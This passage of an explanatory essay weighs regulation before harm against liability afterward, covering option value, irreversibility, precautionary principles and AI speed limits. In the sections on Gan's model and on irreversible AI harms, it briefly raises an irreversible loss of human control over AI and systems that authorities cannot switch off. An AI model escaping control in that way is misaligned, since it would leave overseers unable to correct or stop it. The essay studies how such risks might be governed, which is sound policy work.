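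Under liability, each party instead minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the probability of being sued, *y* is the party's assets, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Parties that could cause more harm take more care, but care stops rising once the harm exceeds their assets. A party also takes too little care unless it is certain to be sued and can pay for the harm in full.

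The regulator in the model knows how harms vary across the group but not how much harm any one party would cause, so it has to set a single standard. The best standard is the amount of care that would be right for a party posing the average danger. Safer parties then take too much care and more dangerous ones take too little.

Used together, a regulatory standard and liability each make up for the other's weakness. The standard raises the care of parties who would otherwise do too little, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous parties to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without lawsuits, which saves money for the safest parties.

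Shavell illustrates this with parties who might each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount in between equally common. If regulation were the only tool, the best standard would require each party to spend $86.12 on care. He then varies the parties' assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better instrument on its own | Best standard if both apply | Parties whose care the standard raises |
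|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those who would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | Everyone |

When injurers have assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing, because nobody takes more care than the standard requires. Shavell proves that regulation alone does as well as the combination whenever assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough. A company with $20 billion that could cause $1 trillion of harm is in a similar position, but its assets are far smaller relative to the harm. So in Shavell's model, it is better to use both for moderate harms and to set a strict standard for very large ones, because the regulator can't rely on lawsuits to make companies take more care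 than a low standard requires.

There are still reasons to keep liability alongside such a standard. In the model, every party has the same assets and can cause only one size of accident. A real company may cause many small accidents as well as a possible disaster, and it can pay for the small ones. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers harms such as death, for which money cannot fully compensate victims, when victims can limit their own exposure to the danger. Negligence liability alone is then inefficient, and it may be best to combine it with regulation.

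Shavell also extends the model to cases where part of the harm depends on a fact that only the regulator knows, such as how toxic a chemical is. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $70 if this part of the harm is as large as the parties expect and $81 if it is larger. If it is smaller, the regulator should set no standard, because the parties already take more than enough care. The extension assumes that the regulator can't simply tell everyone what it knows. Shavell's reason is that such information may be too complex or technical to convey. Where a warning would be enough, the argument for a standard is weaker.

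### When companies cannot predict the court

In Shavell's model, liability is sufficient on its own if every injurer can pay and is certain to be sued. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that negligence liability can fail even then, because a company must choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will require. Economists had generally treated liability and regulation as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to administer. Kolstad and his co-authors wanted to explain why governments so often use both, as they do for drugs and toxic waste.

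The company in the model chooses care *x* to minimise *C(x) + A(x)R(x)*, where *C(x)* is the cost of care, *A(x)* is the expected accident loss, and *R(x)* is the probability that a court will find the care inadequate. Uncertainty affects this choice in two opposite ways. The company may escape liability even if it is careless, so it doesn't count the full benefit of preventing accidents. But extra care also makes a finding of negligence less likely, which gives the company a private benefit beyond the reduction in accidents.

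Whether companies take too much or too little care depends on how uncertain the law is. If they know fairly well what a court will require, they take too much, because a little extra care greatly reduces the chance of liability. If they have very little idea, they take too little, because extra care hardly changes their chances. In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave car accidents as an example of a familiar danger with well-established law, and genetic engineering as one where nobody yet knew how much care was appropriate.

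When there is a minimum safety standard, a company knows that no court will accept less. It therefore takes more care, usually more than the minimum, because complying with the standard is not a complete defence in court. The extra care helps if companies were taking too little and makes matters worse if they were already taking too much, so the standard and liability are complements only in the first case. A comment by Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

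Kolstad and his co-authors found that when a standard operates alongside liability, the government should generally set it below the level of care that would be best for society, because fear of being sued will lead companies to raise their care to that level. They called this result "startling". They make an exception where a lawsuit has no chance of succeeding, in which case regulation should be used alone and require the full amount of care. They suggest this might apply to a harm so new that its victims and effects are unclear, but which people suspect could be catastrophic.

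Their model leaves out bankruptcy, and adding it weakens the argument for a low standard. A company can't lose more than its assets in court, which limits how much care the threat of liability can induce. The company with $20 billion would therefore gain little by exceeding a weak standard, even if it knew exactly what a court would require. If the potential harm were a trillion dollars and the standard were below the best level of care, the company would probably do only what the standard required.

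Mistakes by courts can also discourage useful activities. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) showed that adding regulation to litigation can make society better off by encouraging firms to be more active, even when regulators make mistakes too. Companies that fear unpredictable lawsuits may therefore have reason to want some regulation.

### Galle's case for acting early

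The usual reply to the judgment-proof problem is that a government acting in advance doesn't know enough. Galle answers that even a modest amount of information at that stage removes much of the disadvantage.

His argument mostly concerns taxes and similar charges, which make a company pay for the harm it is likely to cause without telling it what precautions to take. Logue agrees with this part of the argument and applies it to his example of a product with an expected loss of $100 per unit. That loss comes from a rare $10 million harm, so a company with only $2 million in assets would count just $20 of it. A tax of $100 per unit would make the company count the full $100.

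A tax could also work on the trillion-dollar company. It would owe $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so it would spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in tax. This works only if the company can afford the tax. For a $10 trillion harm, it would owe $50 billion even after taking the precaution, so the tax would amount to a ban. That would be right if the business were worth less than the harm it was expected to cause, but a costly mistake if the government had greatly overestimated the danger.

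Setting such a tax takes a lot of information. Shavell (2010) argues in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that a practical tax would usually omit some of the factors that affect expected harm, and that liability avoids this problem as long as injurers pay for whatever harm occurs.

Galle replies that rough categories are often good enough. According to The Regulatory Review, he calculates that sorting harms correctly into two or three categories could remove up to 90% of the inefficiency of charging in advance. His example is a junk-food tax that is higher on a box of Twinkies than on a single Twinkie, because people are more likely to binge on a box. He also suspects that American courts spend too much working out the exact harm in each case.

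Sorting would help the regulator with ten companies. If it could establish that five were harmless, a rule for the other five would cost $5 billion and break even if only one of them were dangerous. But Logue warns that sorting may do more harm than good if dangerous companies can easily pass as safe. Wrongly exempting one dangerous company would cost society $4 billion overall, as much as imposing the precaution on four harmless ones. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the same mistake would cost $49 billion. Galle's rough categories therefore become riskier as the possible harm grows, and a cautious regulator would exempt a company only on strong evidence that it is safe.

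### Logue's reply and the role of insurance

Logue denies that scholars generally prefer to regulate after harm, and he defends that approach only for solvent, well-informed companies. He also thinks Galle exaggerates the danger that companies will lobby their way out of later penalties. Workers' compensation and the federal programme for vaccine injuries pay victims who prove their claims, without a new vote by legislators, and beneficiaries have an interest in defending the system. But these programmes handle a steady flow of fairly small claims, so they are weaker evidence about what a government would do if one enormous claim threatened to destroy a major company.

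Logue's main answer to the judgment-proof problem is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer agrees to pay any damages the company owes later, but charges a premium now. It can charge more for dangerous behaviour or refuse claims unless the company takes certain precautions. Insurance turns the threat of a later lawsuit into costs and conditions that apply before anyone is hurt. Managers who expect to leave before a disaster still must pay this year's premium. Insurers also group customers with similar risks, much as Galle wants regulators to do, and competition gives them a reason to do it accurately.

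The insurance has to be compulsory because those who can't pay for the harm have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Logue acknowledges that requiring insurance is itself a form of anticipatory regulation. It also lets insurers decide who may operate, since a company that no insurer will cover has to stop. Legislators may not accept that. Most American states, for example, have special arrangements to insure drivers whom ordinary insurers have turned down.

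Galle doubts that insurers would make managers more careful. He argues that commercial lenders also lose money if a lawsuit bankrupts a borrower, yet they do little to prevent it. Logue answers that lenders worry about many things that could stop a borrower repaying, whereas liability claims are a liability insurer's whole business. He is probably right about the incentives, but insurers also have to be able to see what their customers do. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. If the insurer can't tell, insurance may make the company less careful than it would have been without it.

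Insurance also depends on the insurer's ability to pay. If the 1% and 0.5% are yearly chances, full cover at a fair price would cost the trillion-dollar company $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the company would take the precaution. But an insurer with $50 billion in capital could lose only $50 billion, so it might offer a discount of as little as $0.25 billion, a quarter of what the precaution costs. Logue's confidence in insurers also rests partly on their data about past accidents, and no such data exists for a disaster that has never happened.

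A requirement to carry $50 billion of insurance could still make companies more careful about accidents up to roughly that size. Liability alone would make the trillion-dollar company buy its precaution only if its assets and insurance together reached about $200 billion and the insurers had the money to pay.

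## What changes when the harm cannot be undone?

The main argument for regulating after harm is that the regulator knows more by then, but that knowledge helps only if someone can still act on it. A recall can repair a car's brakes before they fail, but nobody can restore an ancient forest after learning how much it was worth. Irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for acting early. How much stronger the case becomes depends on what people would learn, or what protection they would build, in the time gained by acting early.

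### Paying to keep a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic analysis of irreversible decisions in 1974. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) retells their example, in which a government must either keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how much each use is worth. The government can keep the forest now and log it later, but it can't undo the logging. Logging therefore gives up the chance to decide later with better information, a loss that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the ...", and the size of that adjustment is the option value.

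Fisher later set out three conditions under which a reversible choice deserves this extra credit: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty may shrink over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. People pay for options in ordinary life too. An investor may buy land whose gold is too expensive to mine today, because the owner can start mining if costs fall.

### A two-period example

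Suppose people could use a new technology for two periods. It has a 98% chance of being safe, which would make it worth 10 per period, and a 2% chance of being dangerous, in which case it is worth nothing and causes a permanent loss of 800 as soon as anyone uses it. For simplicity, a benefit next period counts as much as one today.

Using the technology now brings an expected benefit of 19.6 (98% of 20) and an expected loss of 16 (2% of 800), so its net expected value is 3.6. A regulator who compared this only with a permanent ban would approve the technology. Suppose, however, that a test could show for certain, after one period, whether the technology is dangerous. Waiting for the test gives up the first period's benefit but removes the whole expected loss. Waiting is therefore worth 9.8 (98% of 10), which is 6.2 more than using the technology now.

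If the danger were apparent at once and the authorities could stop the harm at 50, using the technology now would be worth 19.6 minus 1, or 18.6, and waiting for the test would be a mistake. The technology would be as likely to be dangerous as before, but people could limit the harm once they discovered the danger.

Finally, suppose the harm is permanent again but the regulator learns nothing by waiting. After one period the regulator faces the same 2% chance of losing 800, with only one period of benefits left. Using the technology then would be worth 9.8 − 16 = −6.2, so the regulator would not allow it. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and using the technology now is better.

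| Situation | Use now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of 800, conclusive test | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| Harm stopped at 50, conclusive test | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| Permanent loss of 800, nothing learned | 3.6 | 0 |
| Permanent loss of 800, test that detects the danger half the time | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Nothing learned, but protection cuts the loss to 300 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Irreversibility favours delay only if delay brings enough knowledge or protection. A test that never raises a false alarm would have to detect a real danger more than 61% of the time to justify waiting for it. If nobody learned anything but engineers built defences in the meantime, those defences would have to cut the loss from 800 to below 310. If the chance of danger were under about 1.2%, using the technology now would be better than waiting, even for a perfect test.

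The length of the delay matters too. If the technology would be useful for a hundred periods, each period of waiting would cost 9.8 and a conclusive test would still save only 16, so it would be worth waiting one period for the result but not two. If the possible loss were 8,000, the test would save 160, which would justify waiting up to sixteen periods.

The biggest gain in the example comes from being able to stop the harm, which raises the value of using the technology now by 15. The test adds only 6.2. If the authorities can stop the harm before it reaches 490, using the technology now is better than waiting. But they need to notice the danger and act quickly, and EPA's first asbestos ban shows that legal authority alone doesn't guarantee speed.

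### Precautions can be irreversible too

In 2006 Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, turned option value into a rule for regulators, which he called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators should pay extra to keep their options open when a harm may be irreversible and they are unsure how likely, how large or how soon it is. He sums this up as "act, then learn". By acting he means taking precautions, so his advice matches the advice to wait in the example above, where waiting meant holding back the technology.

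Richard Posner, a federal judge, applied this reasoning to climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long that a country can't wait for certainty and then reverse the damage. Posner argued that modest cuts in emissions now would give countries the option to slow or stop warming later at lower cost.

Sunstein accepts Posner's argument but says it omits the irreversible losses that precautions cause. A company that installs pollution-control equipment can't get its money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which carry their own permanent dangers. Fisher himself wrote that it was unclear in the abstract whether option value justified spending on climate policy sooner or later, and some economists have used the same theory to argue for spending less until more is known. Sunstein thinks the losses from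 climate change are large enough to justify big cuts in emissions. Since both cutting emissions and not cutting them can cause irreversible losses, his conclusion depends on his estimates of how large the losses are in each case.

In the two-period example, precaution causes an irreversible loss, because nobody ever recovers the benefit of the first period. If the technology were a medicine, that loss would include people who died waiting for it. If a safe technology is worth more than about 16 per period, using it now is better than waiting for even a conclusive test. At 20 per period, for instance, using it now is worth 23.2 and waiting is worth 19.6.

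Sunstein also points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it doesn't call for a special principle. A harm has to be both lasting and serious to justify expensive precautions. American courts take a similar view of preliminary injunctions, which stop someone from acting during a case. The claimant has to show that the harm would be both irreparable and serious.

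People who call the extinction of a species irreversible may mean that the species was unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it. Sunstein treats this as a separate sense of irreversibility. It doesn't determine how much a regulator should spend, but it is a reason against relying on damages, which assume that money can make up for a loss.

The National Environmental Policy Act, a US statute, requires federal agencies to consider irreversible losses before they approve a project with major environmental effects. For a road or a power plant with such effects, the agency must describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" the project involves. It may still approve the project after doing so.

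### Learning by waiting

In the example, a single test settles everything, but in reality people learn about a technology slowly. Economists have recently modeled how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about it. Their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about where that knowledge comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes with time. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch when

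*extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck after a disaster)*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would become apparent, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Irreversibility is the only reason to delay in this model. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

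Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% chance of disaster, which takes an average of 20 years to appear, and a 50% chance that a sector is stuck with the new technology. The damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with that technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

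A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement could lead to more harm later. The other is that when future gains are growing quickly, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

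The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so society loses almost nothing by not using it. Learning is also very slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen only from 20% to about 8%, and at the lower growth rate the formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should be using the technology. Much faster adoption would make sense if the technology were useful immediately, or if a test could reveal more about the risk than the absence of a disaster does.

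In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and terrible for democracy, so the most harmful use might come first. A uniform tax on the technology would slow everyone down but couldn't change the order. In the model, a regulator can always do better than no regulation by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, but it has to know roughly which sectors those are.

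### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people would learn just as fast if nobody used the technology. They defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that trying it in a few sectors might be best if early use taught people more. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) report in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that Joshua Gans analysed that case and found that learning can be a reason to adopt AI faster if people learn about its harms by using it and can stop using it.

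Guerreiro and his co-authors study a developer who can first release an AI system to a limited group of users, which they call beta testing. A larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also suffers more harm if the system is bad. After the test, the developer either releases the system to everybody or withdraws it. Developers in the model are more optimistic than the rest of society and ignore most of the harm to others, so they test on too many people and release systems they should withdraw.

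Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will. This weakness of liability is separate from the judgment-proof problem, because it remains even if the developer can pay in full. A tax on expected harm also fails, because the right tax depends on what the developer believes. The regulator can't observe that, and the developer can lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

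The model's solution is a form of pre-market approval. The regulator decides whether a system needs a limited trial and, after the trial, whether the developer may release it widely. The regulator doesn't have to know what the developer believes. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers couldn't pay for all the harm. The two versions disagree, which is a reason not to treat either as a blueprint.

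Guerreiro and colleagues say that people used to find it implausible that companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. Their counterexample is Project Glasswing, under which the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

The argument for limited trials depends on being able to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and his co-authors treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period no longer counts. A trial is then worthless because nobody can act on the result. The argument also depends on a small trial causing only a small harm. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing in the two-period example, but a trial on 5% of users would reveal any danger. If the trial could cause only 5% of the loss, or 40, then running it and deciding afterwards would be worth about 9.5, nearly as much as a conclusive test without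 any users. If even a small trial could cause the full loss of 800, the same plan would be worth minus 5.7. Trials on a few users therefore make sense for a system that might give bad medical advice, but much less sense for one that might help somebody start a pandemic.

### A limit on speed

People usually learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and a regulator may not know how much a company has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works well despite this ignorance. In their model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period, in development or in use, and can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing than society to take risks because it escapes some of the harm or receives a disproportionate share of the gains.

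The best worst-case guarantee provably comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company may scale up in each period. The regulator can raise the cap if the technology looks safe at the current scale, and leaves it unchanged if worrying evidence appears.

The regulator sets the cap at the pace at which it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, society does as well as it would have under the regulator's direct control. If the company goes more slowly, it must have seen something worrying or expect to learn something useful. Because the company cares less about harm than society does, anything that makes it hesitate would also have made a well-informed regulator hesitate, so society does at least as well when the company holds back. A tax on each step might do better if the regulator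 knew exactly what the company believed and wanted, but it could do much worse if the regulator was wrong.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, this is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep. Under other rules, the company might slow down or speed up to influence what the regulator does next, or the regulator might come to prefer a different rule partway through. A rule that the regulator wants to keep is useful because governments often retreat under pressure, as NHTSA's proposal to delay its braking standard suggests.

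The guarantee protects the regulator if it misjudges the company, but not if it misjudges how dangerous the technology is. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator starts with an estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful, and it knows how good or bad each outcome would be. If that estimate is far too low, the regulator will set the cap far too high.

They are also cautious about when to impose a limit. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up.

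### Time to build protection

Delay can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology may become safe over time. How much time is needed depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a government can promise when it doesn't know how quickly that will happen.

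Gan considers a government that wants to limit the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The government also doesn't want to delay any stage of development by more than a year, because a foreign rival might overtake it. AI developers divide their computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The risk at any moment is

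*λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)*,

where *h* is the danger of operating the current system, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* can change as the technology becomes more capable.

Gan takes most of the key numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The government sets a risk ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final system would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling would take about 17 months.

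The deadline allows 30 months, so this looks feasible. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Gan describes a policy that keeps them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The companies spend a year only on safety research and then follow their original path a year late. Because their total computing power has grown in the meantime, following that path takes a smaller share of it, and they put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

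These numbers come from judgments rather than measurements. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys give median probabilities of 5 to 10% for a catastrophe of this kind, far below 75%. Even outside the scenario, a promise to limit both risk and delay depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

In the model, slowing down can also backfire. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development leaves each step as dangerous as before and exposes people to each dangerous system for longer. A proposal to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the safety research were useless. The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. A year-long pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to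 15%. A pause very late in the process would make things worse, because the existing system would already be dangerous and would keep running.

The rule that delay must bring knowledge or protection has one exception. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the companies later pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly. This assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the danger per month from new steps. If rushing made each step more dangerous, the pause could raise the risk.

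### What a regulator can measure

A regulator can enforce a limit only on something it can observe. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can count the users and report the number, so a cap on users is fairly easy to enforce. But such a cap does little to reduce dangers that arise inside the company before release.

Computing power is the next easiest to observe. Gan cites research finding that regulators can detect large amounts of it and can distinguish training a system from running it for customers. Distinguishing safety research from research that makes systems more capable is harder, and a company required to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would be tempted to label some of its other research as safety work. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of progress. In Gan's scenario, AI research becomes ten times as fast for the same amount of computing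 because the systems help to improve their successors. A regulator that wanted development to continue at a steady speed would have to keep lowering its cap on computing power.

The risk itself is the hardest to observe. A ceiling on monthly risk relies on outside assessors to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Even a ceiling that worked perfectly could allow a total chance of catastrophe of about 77%, if monthly risk stayed at the level Gan sets for all 30 months. The total chance is much lower under the policies Gan simulates because they keep monthly risk well below the ceiling most of the time.

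An adaptive limit also has to change quickly. American agencies usually take a year or two to finish even an ordinary rule after proposing it, while Gan's full-speed scenario lasts 18 months. A cap that needed a new rulemaking for each change would often be out of date before it took effect. A permit system would suit Koh and Sanguanmoo's idea better, because the cap would stay the same until the regulator approved the next increase in scale.

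### Which harms of AI are irreversible?

Many harms from AI systems end when people stop using the system. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans, the bank can switch it off, review the decisions and pay compensation. A regulator can also order a company to delete its system, as the FTC did with Everalbum. For such systems, the figure of 50 in the example is closer to the truth than 800, if somebody notices the harm. Some harms, though, appear too slowly for a short trial to reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by assuming that early effects only roughly predict later ones.

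Other uses are technically reversible but hard to give up. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to remove chatbots from secondary education even after it is clear that they harm learning. Businesses that have dismissed experienced staff and rebuilt their work around an AI system might find it just as hard to go back. Nobody knows how common this will be. In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a one-in-two chance of being unable to go back, and the length of the delay they recommend depends on that assumption.

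Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is irreversible in a stricter sense. Once other people have copied them, the developer can't get them back, and a recall order would work only on those who chose to obey it. The same is true if someone steals the weights. The weights of a weak model may never cause serious harm, but a developer that publishes them gives up the ability to stop any harm that does occur, and that ability was what mattered most in the two-period example. A regulator that wants to rely on withdrawing dangerous systems therefore has to act before publication.

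An AI system that helped someone release a pathogen could lead to a great many deaths before anyone traced the cause, and switching the system off would not stop the disease. Regulating after harm would work even less well if people lost control of an advanced AI system, because the authorities might be unable to switch it off. Testing the finished system would not completely remove this danger, since the developer has to build it first. If building it is itself dangerous, the regulator has to decide before it is built, using evidence from weaker systems.

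## Should regulators act on a possible catastrophe whose probability is unknown?

Every calculation about irreversible harm began with a probability, such as a 2% chance that a new technology was dangerous. Before anyone has built the technology, a regulator may have no such figure. It can often still decide whether to act if it knows roughly how bad the worst outcome would be and how much a precaution would cost. But it also needs some reason to think the danger is more than negligible and the precaution would reduce it. The dispute over AI is largely about whether regulators have such reasons.

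### The precautionary principle and its critics

Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, treats this as a weak form of the precautionary principle and does not object to it. People buy smoke detectors without being certain of a fire. But the declaration covers only cost-effective measures, so regulators still have to work out which ones are worth the money.

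The strong form of the precautionary principle demands much more. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, "the activities should not proceed" if people do not fully understand the harm they might do. In 1998 a meeting of environmentalists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Drug licensing does the same, but only for drugs, whereas the declaration applies to any threat to health or the environment.

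Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every course of action, including precaution. His best example is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have led to more than 100 deaths a year, so the principle seems to require the proposed limit of 10. But the stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Some researchers think expensive regulation kills people by making them poorer, and their lowest estimate is one death for every $7 million spent. At that rate, the stricter limit could cause about 30 deaths a year. Higher water bills might also drive people to private wells, which contain more arsenic. Sunstein doesn't vouch for these estimates, but they only have to be possible, because a possible harm is enough to trigger the strong principle.

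The same problem arises with new crops. Golden rice was engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. European rules on genetic modification may have delayed its arrival on the market by up to ten years, according to estimates cited in *Rules for Robots* (Broughel, 2023).

This objection defeats a principle that covers every possible harm, but it is weaker against one that covers only catastrophes, because a $200 million water bill can't destroy a society. Sunstein himself thought that a refashioned principle could ensure that regulators consider unlikely catastrophes carefully, as long as they also weigh the risks that regulation creates.

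### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Cass Sunstein proposed a version of the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, as a companion to his principle for irreversible harm. Under it, regulators should take special precautions against catastrophic worst cases but must still count what those precautions cost and the dangers they create.

He argues in part that people neglect the expected value of rare disasters. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that ten million people will die amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. In most years, though, nobody dies and officials see nothing to fix. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, so they can underestimate a disaster that has never happened.

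Politicians also have a reason to delay. Today's voters and companies pay for a precaution, while the benefit may come decades later and may be that a disaster doesn't happen. An official who refuses to spend the money will probably have left office before anyone can tell whether that was a mistake.

Neglect and delay would be problems even if everyone knew the probability of catastrophe. Sunstein's remaining argument is about cases where regulators have no reliable probabilities, which the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty and distinguished from risk in 1921. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein uses AI as one example, asking on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm from it in the next 50 years is 10%, 20% or 60%.

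Many regulators face only bounded uncertainty, where they may know, for instance, that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, but nothing more precise. A break-even calculation is then often enough. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the cost. The method fails if the costs and the benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

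One traditional answer is to treat all the outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, since a regulator who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal. The probabilities also depend on how the outcomes are listed. If the possible outcomes are "extinction" and "no extinction", the chance of extinction is 50%. If "no extinction" is split into "some harm" and "no harm", it falls to 33%.

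### Maximin and the objections to it

Under maximin, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Sunstein illustrates the rule with one option whose outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another whose outcomes range from −6 to 15. The table adds an option that could end in catastrophe.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | −5 |
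| Bold, with an ordinary downside | 15 | −6 |
| Bold, with a catastrophic downside | 15 | −6,000 |

Under maximin, the regulator chooses the cautious option over the other two. This looks timid if the worst outcome is an ordinary loss, because the regulator gives up a possible gain of 5 to avoid an extra loss of 1. But giving up the same gain avoids an extra loss of 5,995 if the worst outcome is catastrophic.

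The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But he thought it made sense only when the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to reformulate the precautionary principle. In his example, with one option you either win $100 or get shot, and with the other you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should take the second. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block a policy by inventing a disaster.

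Critics call it trivial that people should pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Sunstein accepts that real disputes are seldom so easy. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI, for example, would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. To apply maximin to such cases, regulators must drop Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little about the gains, and then decide how much they are willing to lose.

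Economists also objected that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome, while the other is certain to produce a very bad outcome that is slightly better than the terrible one. A person following maximin would choose the second, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example works only because it includes probabilities, and that maximin is meant for cases where they are unknown. He concedes that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty, for example if the regulator knows that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%.

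Milton Friedman argued that people always assign probabilities, and that their choices, such as whether to fly or take a dangerous job, reveal them. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer odds from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. Similarly, if someone draws from an urn of blue and green balls without knowing the mix, that choice isn't evidence of what the urn contains.

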